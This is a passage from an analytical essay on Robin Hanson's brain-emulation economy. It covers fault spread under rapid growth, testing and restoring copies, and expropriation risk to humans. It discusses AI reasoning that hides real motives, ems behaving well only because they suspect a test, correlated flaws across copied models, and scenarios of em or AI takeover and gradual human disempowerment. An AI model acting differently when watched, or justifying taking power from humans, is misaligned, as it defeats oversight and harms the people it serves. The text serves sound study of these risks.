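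Other faults appear only at large scale. A market may cope well with a thousand copies of the same trader but crash when a million of them decide to sell. Suppose a fault appears once there are a thousand times as many copies at work as in the original trial. The economy would take 150 years to grow a thousandfold at today's pace, but only ten months if it doubled every month. By then, ems would have lived through more than eight centuries since the trial, so those who ran it would have retired. If the remedy took another three months, the faulty activity would grow eightfold in the meantime.

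OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This should be less of a problem with ems, because Hanson assumes that their abilities barely change. The surprises would come from their numbers and institutions.

Even simple programming errors can stay hidden for years. Another commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* mentioned two flaws in software used across the internet. Heartbleed, in an encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, in a logging tool, for about seven. An economy that doubled every month would double about 24 times in two years and about 84 times in seven.

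That comparison is too pessimistic if the main problem was that too few people were reading the code. Only one or two people maintained the encryption library, and an em programmer could fit two years of reading into 18 hours. But Hanson also expects low wages to lead em programmers to favour performance over abstraction, and very fast ems to spend whole lifetimes building a single system alone or in small teams. Outsiders might find such a system very hard to check.

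Extra time helps least with concealment, because a dishonest system can use it too. Developers can watch an AI model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but Fortune cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning. Hanson suggests that ems could inspect each other more directly, with one em reading the surface of another's mind by putting matching brain areas into matching states. That might expose a lie as an em told it, but probably not an intention the em wasn't thinking about at the time.

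### Restoring and testing copies

Hanson estimates that ems could save copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. At 1,000 times human speed, that is about three times a second in real time. If an experiment damaged an em's mind, its operator could restore a copy saved just before. Investigators could also question an old copy to find out what the em had known or intended at the time of an accident or crime.

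However, restoring an em from an earlier copy doesn't undo what it did, such as selling a secret or wrecking a power station. The restored copy also lacks everything the em learned after the save. Operators also need to know when the fault began so that they can choose a copy saved before it, and if an error in the original scan caused the fault, every archived copy has it.

Trials on copies look more powerful, because an employer could train one em, test it thoroughly and only then make a million more. AI companies already do something similar. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides its precautions by stage: sealed environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protections for public release.

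Copying would let testers find even rare faults quickly. If a fault appears on average once in a million hours of work, testers need about three million hours for a 95% chance of seeing it. A thousand copies running at 1,000 times human speed would finish those hours in three hours of clock time. A workforce of a billion would do the same amount of work in eleven seconds of subjective time. Without the test, that workforce would run into the fault about a thousand times every subjective hour. The testers would have to vary the situations, though, since identical copies facing the same situation would mostly do the same thing.

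The slow changes in personality that Binder fears would also be easier to catch. Suppose such a change appears after 50 years of experience. A test copy run at 10,000 times human speed would reach that age in under two days, while workers copied at the same moment would have aged only five years. Their employer would then have 16 days before the workers reached the same age. Hanson also expects ems to learn what lies ahead from older copies in the same jobs, which would give workers some warning even without a test.

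Operators could test ems' loyalty in simulations that the ems couldn't tell from reality. Hanson expects ems to agree to this. An em with an unusual chance to steal or betray would suspect a test and behave especially well. If only one such chance in a hundred were real, betrayal would be worthwhile only for an em that valued success more than 99 times as much as it feared getting caught.

That works as a deterrent, but it makes the test less informative. An em that behaves because it suspects a simulation shows little about what it would do if it were sure nobody was watching. The stakes in a real coup could also be more than 99 times the penalty. Testers would learn most from ems that didn't suspect anything, and would need to keep inventing new tests to find them.

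Such testing raises a moral problem if ems have experiences that matter. Shulman expects most experimental changes to em brains to leave the subjects mentally ill or impaired, and the method depends on deleting the failures. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe ten challenges for developers who want to avoid both creating dangerous AI systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. The most thorough tests would often be the cruellest, so an em society that gave test copies rights would miss some faults it could otherwise have found.

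Copying also spreads any flaw the tests miss. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson expects all the workers who do a given range of tasks to be copies of the same intensively trained em. Suppose electricians everywhere were copies of one such em, and it had misunderstood a safety rule or could fall for a particular trick. Every city would then have the same weakness in its power supply, even if the cities were bitter rivals and electricians earned a tiny share of all wages. A clan could quickly send a correction to all its members, but replacing them with copies of a corrected original would erase what they had learned since they were copied.

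### Local failures and shared ones

Hanson accepts some failures mainly because each venture would be only a small part of the world. Suppose a thousand ventures of equal size each have a 1% chance per month of escaping their owners' control. If the failures are independent, about ten ventures fail each month and owners lose 1% of the economy. With the economy doubling every month, the remaining ventures would make up that loss in less than 11 hours. They could also study what went wrong, and customers could move to ventures that had avoided the problem.

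Now suppose that all thousand ventures rely on copies with the same flaw, and that each month has a 1% chance of something triggering it everywhere. The average loss is still 1% a month, but owners lose either nothing or everything. The chance of losing everything is 11% over a year and 21% over two. Having a thousand ventures gives no protection, because none of them could rescue the others.

Other AI may be closer to this second case than ems are. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, a 2022 exchange with Hanson, one participant pointed out that many AI systems might be copies of one base model, or of models trained in similar ways, and so might act together. To keep failures independent, rival ventures would have to use workers with different origins and training, even when one version was the most productive.

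Competition punishes any firm that stops to investigate a mistake. If a firm with 10% of its market stopped growing for 11 days while its rivals doubled monthly, its share would fall to about 8%. A three-month investigation would leave it with 1.4%. At today's pace of growth, neither pause would noticeably change its share. OpenAI has said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The company argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposed that all developers follow the same rules. The case for common rules would be much stronger in an em economy, but rivals would have only days to agree on a halt before the delay did significant harm.

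Shulman describes how such a race could change ems. If an alteration made ems more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, the first groups to adopt it would outbid the others for hardware. Cautious groups would have to follow or go out of business. Every group might see the danger and still adopt the alteration, so noticing the fault wouldn't be enough to correct it.

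Some failures can't be corrected later. A human who dies without being scanned can't be restored from an archive as an em can. A dictatorship staffed by loyal copies might last indefinitely. Shulman also warns that competition could gradually produce a population that earlier humans and ems would have considered worthless. Its members might see nothing to correct. He therefore suggests focusing on the first ems, by choosing, testing and training them very carefully while there are still few of them.

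## Whether ordinary humans keep their wealth and influence

The retired humans in Hanson's forecast start the em era owning nearly everything, including land, shares, bonds and patents. Hanson told Klein that they also have the Earth outside the em cities to themselves, "at least for a while".

### Living on investments

Suppose a retired human spends $3,000 a month, prices stay the same, and savings grow as fast as the economy. The savings last indefinitely if they start above a certain amount:

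required savings = monthly spending / monthly growth rate

If the economy doubles every month, it grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.693 a month, and the required savings are about $4,300. They rise to $52,000 if it doubles every year, and to $780,000 if it doubles every 15 years, as it does today.

Small differences in starting wealth would matter a great deal. With monthly doubling, someone who began with $4,000 would be broke in under four months. Someone who began with $5,000 would have $2.8 million after a year, and someone who began with $50,000 would have $187 million. People who began with no assets would get no investment returns.

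Growth doesn't help people afford things whose prices rise as fast as the economy. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a 2010 Overcoming Bias post replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson accepts that richer neighbours can outbid people for scarce goods such as land with a sea view. If ems' demand for land and energy made food and rent double in price every month too, $36,000 would last exactly a year. People who owned farmland would be much safer than tenants.

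Owners would also need the right kind of capital. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that the aristocracy owned capital and controlled politics, yet lost its relative power during the industrial revolution, partly because the form of capital changed. Someone whose savings were all in office buildings might get no share of the em economy's growth.

### Insurance against losing every job at once

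Hanson has long recommended insurance for people who own little. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he first defines the event to insure against, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, by a set date. A seller then splits a broad bundle of the world's shares, bonds and property into two claims. Workers buy the claim that delivers the bundle if the event happens, and investors buy the claim that delivers it if the event doesn't. One claim always pays out, so the seller takes no risk. Workers who lose their jobs early can sell their claims as soon as the event looks likely.

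In a note he added later, Hanson estimated that insurance against losing a job to robots would cost about $300 a year for a worker who earns $30,000 and faces a 1% yearly risk. The policy would pay out one year's wages. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson forecasts, and prices stayed stable, that would be more than enough, since $3,600 would provide $30,000 a year indefinitely. With yearly doubling, the worker would need $43,000. If robots took the jobs but growth stayed at today's pace, the worker would need about $650,000, and the premium would be around $6,500 a year.

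Hanson also hopes the price of the workers' claim, as a fraction of the whole bundle's price, would show how likely the event is. But the event may make the bundle far more valuable, and then the fraction would overstate the probability. If the event had a 10% chance of happening and would make the bundle ten times as valuable, the workers' claim would sell for about half the price of the bundle instead of a tenth.

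Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson answered that society would suffer less if more people had insurance. He thinks regulations may currently prevent firms from selling such claims to workers, and he has not yet persuaded anyone he knows who worries about AI to pursue the idea. The claims would be worthless if courts stopped enforcing them once humans had only property to offer.

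### Why ems might respect human property

In a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree would look for low prices and protection from theft, and wouldn't worry much about how the locals answered surveys about their values. He concluded that humans should care more about living under the same law as robots than about whether robots share their values.

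Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial order everyone relies on, and partly because some retirees are their parents and friends. *The Age of Em* suggests that ems may leave humans and their wealth alone for the same reasons, if they use the same courts, banks and governments as humans and keep social ties to them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recommends strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that later generations would fear that breaking them would make other contracts unsafe too. He accepts that this wouldn't work in every scenario.

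Humans might also have allies in ems who can no longer compete for work. These ems retire to slower speeds and live on savings, so they need secure property as much as humans do. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), compares them to today's organised pensioners, who have political influence out of proportion to their numbers.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument about AI systems. Using game theory, they conclude that under today's law humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both sides. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. By the same reasoning, Hanson's protection works only if ems have something to lose, because ems without property would have little reason to defend property law. Bryan Caplan, the colleague who had attacked the growth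 forecast, doubts that they would have anything to lose. He wrote in Econlib (2016) that most people, and therefore their legal systems, would not see ems as human, and that most ems would effectively be slaves.

A shared legal system also doesn't rule out robbing one group. Henry VIII seized England's monasteries in the 1530s, and English courts went on enforcing contracts between everyone else. Ems might likewise decide that humans are a distinct enough group to rob without threatening anyone else's property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advised living intermingled to avoid this, so that alliances would cross the line between "them" and "us". In his em scenario, humans live far from the cities, among neighbours who think a thousand times faster than they do. That would make social ties hard to maintain, so the slow em retirees seem the most promising link between the two groups.

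### Caplan's calculation

In his June 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan argued that even a small risk would add up, because so many generations of ems would pass in one human year. He supposed that each generation had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity and put the chance per human year at around 40%. The formula is:

chance of expropriation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance per generation and n is the number of generations. Caplan's result requires about 100 generations a year, so at 1,000 times human speed each generation would last only ten subjective years. Hanson expects an em's career to last about a century, which gives ten generations a year.

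| Length of an em generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

The formula also assumes that each generation has the same, independent chance of expropriating humans. But generations inherit laws and habits, so one that respects human property makes it more likely that the next will too. Suppose there is a 95% chance that em institutions are completely safe and a 5% chance that they are so weak that each generation has a 10% chance of expropriating humans. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the risk over 100 generations is only 5%, because most of the uncertainty is about which kind of institutions ems have.

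The risk could also change over time. Caplan expects it to rise, because within a few generations ems would develop their own identity and social circles while remaining much poorer than the humans they outnumbered. If the risk started at 0.5% per generation and doubled every 25 generations, the chance of expropriation within 100 generations would be more than 90%. If it instead halved every 25 generations as respect for human property became a tradition, the chance would be 16%.

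Hanson replied that Caplan "misreads me as trying to offer more reassurance than I can." He had called a comfortable retirement a reasonable hope, which is different from telling people not to worry. He added that even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what might happen to them afterward. Caplan answered on Econlib that this missed the point. Caplan's own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within about a year, and he asked Hanson where it went wrong.

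A 40% chance is too low to call "probably", and nobody has evidence for the 0.5% figure. But Caplan is right that Hanson's hope requires human property rights to survive a thousand years of the emulations' subjective time in each calendar year, and few families today still hold what their ancestors owned in 1026.

Caplan doesn't expect this disaster. He thinks employers would copy humble workaholics, who would be too docile to threaten anyone. His calculation is about the ems Hanson describes, who have ordinary human motives.

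### Steering as owners, voters or founders

Caplan thinks humans will remain in charge if ems leave human property alone, much as shareholders are in charge of workers. When a reader suggested that humans would control ems from the beginning, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy and pointed out how little stockholders have over public companies today. Human owners would also be far too slow to check most of what ems did.

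Humans' share of wealth could also shrink without any theft. In the table's scenario, humans start with 90% of all wealth, while ems reinvest everything they earn and double their wealth every month. Humans reinvest less because they spend part of their returns or lose it to taxes and managers.

| Share of returns humans spend or lose | Human share of wealth after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
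| None | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 63% |
| 25% | 53% | 12% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.2% |

Humans could live well on far less than half their returns, since those returns would soon be enormous. Taxes and managers' fees are the bigger danger, because they usually take a percentage. If they took a quarter of the returns on human investments and ems avoided similar losses, humans would hold barely half the world's wealth within a year.

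Humans would lose their voting majority faster. If a billion ems had one vote each and their number doubled monthly, they would match today's eight billion humans in three months. After a year, humans would have 0.2% of the votes. Anyone who could afford hardware could create voters, so countries would have to limit copying or give up the rule of one vote per person. Humans could keep the vote to themselves, but they would depend on ems to explain the choices and carry out the decisions, because even a billion ems at 1,000 times human speed would do 99% of the world's thinking.

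Humans would have the most influence at the start. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* quotes Caplan's point that humans would initially decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies would wake up in. They could also write the first laws, choose the first judges and decide whether ems may own property. It is uncertain how long those choices would last. Ten months after the founding, the first constitution would seem slightly older to a typical em than Magna Carta seems to us today, and only a few clauses of Magna Carta are still law. Archived copies of the founders could explain what the founders had meant, but they couldn't enforce it.

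### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose influence to AI even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. Consumer spending is around 70% of GDP in the United States. If machines did the work, elections might continue while states had less and less reason to act on the results.

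The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. An em city that taxed em firms and employed em police would similarly depend less on humans.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could follow if machines outbid humans for land and energy, or if the supply chains that humans need stopped being profitable to maintain. State support for people who have lost their wages can also weaken their influence, because they no longer have the leverage of taxpayers and the state gains leverage over them. This is an argument for Hanson's insurance, which would give workers assets of their own, though courts would still have to protect those assets.

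Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans who lost their wages would still have income, because they would own the capital and could have AI invest it for them. If competition drove AI wages down to subsistence, as Hanson expects for ems, human income from capital would far exceed AI income. Davidson thinks a more likely danger is that a small group of owners and officials would keep power while everyone else lost it. He doubts that the few dozen people running the leading states and companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

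This is a good objection to the claim that humans must become poor, but a weaker one to the claim that they would lose influence. The British king, for example, has no say in how much tax is collected in his name. Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. But in an economy that doubled every month, humans could lose most of their share of wealth in the year between two shareholders' meetings.

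Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society heading for catastrophe without serious opposition, as if every feedback made matters worse. People act on their expectations, as when depositors who fear a bank failure cause one by withdrawing their money. Workers who expected ems to replace them might organise, vote for bans or sabotage data centres years before the first doubling. That could slow the change or improve the first rules, but Jedlička argues that it could also cause a major social conflict. Humans would have most leverage during the transition, while the economy still needed their work. A later revolt might only persuade ems that humans were dangerous.

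### Whether em control would be a loss

Kulveit and colleagues treat the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe. Hanson is less troubled because he regards ems as our descendants. He advises readers tempted to fight the em future to look at it first from the point of view of its typical residents, and to listen to their criticisms of our time. If ems are people, a world run by trillions of them is still run by people, though not by biological humans.

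Caplan asks why mere simulations would be conscious. If they aren't conscious, the em era matters because of how biological humans live in it, and he complains that only about 2% of Hanson's book deals with them. Hanson has no proof that ems would be conscious, but he argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect their ems to be treated decently or be killed against their will.

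Alexander is willing to treat ems as people but doubts that they would stay recognisably human. Hanson suggests that employers might favour ems who accept changes that suppress sexual desire. Alexander adds simulated stimulants that would stop a worker's mind from wandering, and switches that would let bosses control their workers' feelings of reward. Drugs and brain surgery can already make crude versions of these changes, so they wouldn't require a deep understanding of the brain. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and an economy in which algorithms trade with each other and nobody is left to benefit. He also rejects the idea that we should accept our descendants' values just because our ancestors would have disliked ours.

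His objection makes Caplan's docile ems less comforting. Selecting and altering ems for obedience would make human property safer, but it would also remove much of what makes control by ems acceptable. Ems with ordinary motives would be better successors, but they might see expropriation as a kind of land reform. They could reasonably ask why trillions of them should work for bare subsistence while a few billion idle humans owned most of the world.

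Ems wouldn't have to impoverish humans. After ten doublings, giving every human today's average income would take only a thousandth of the economy's output, provided that food and land hadn't become much more expensive. Ems could easily afford that, but they might never consider it if their employers had edited out their feelings for their human relatives.
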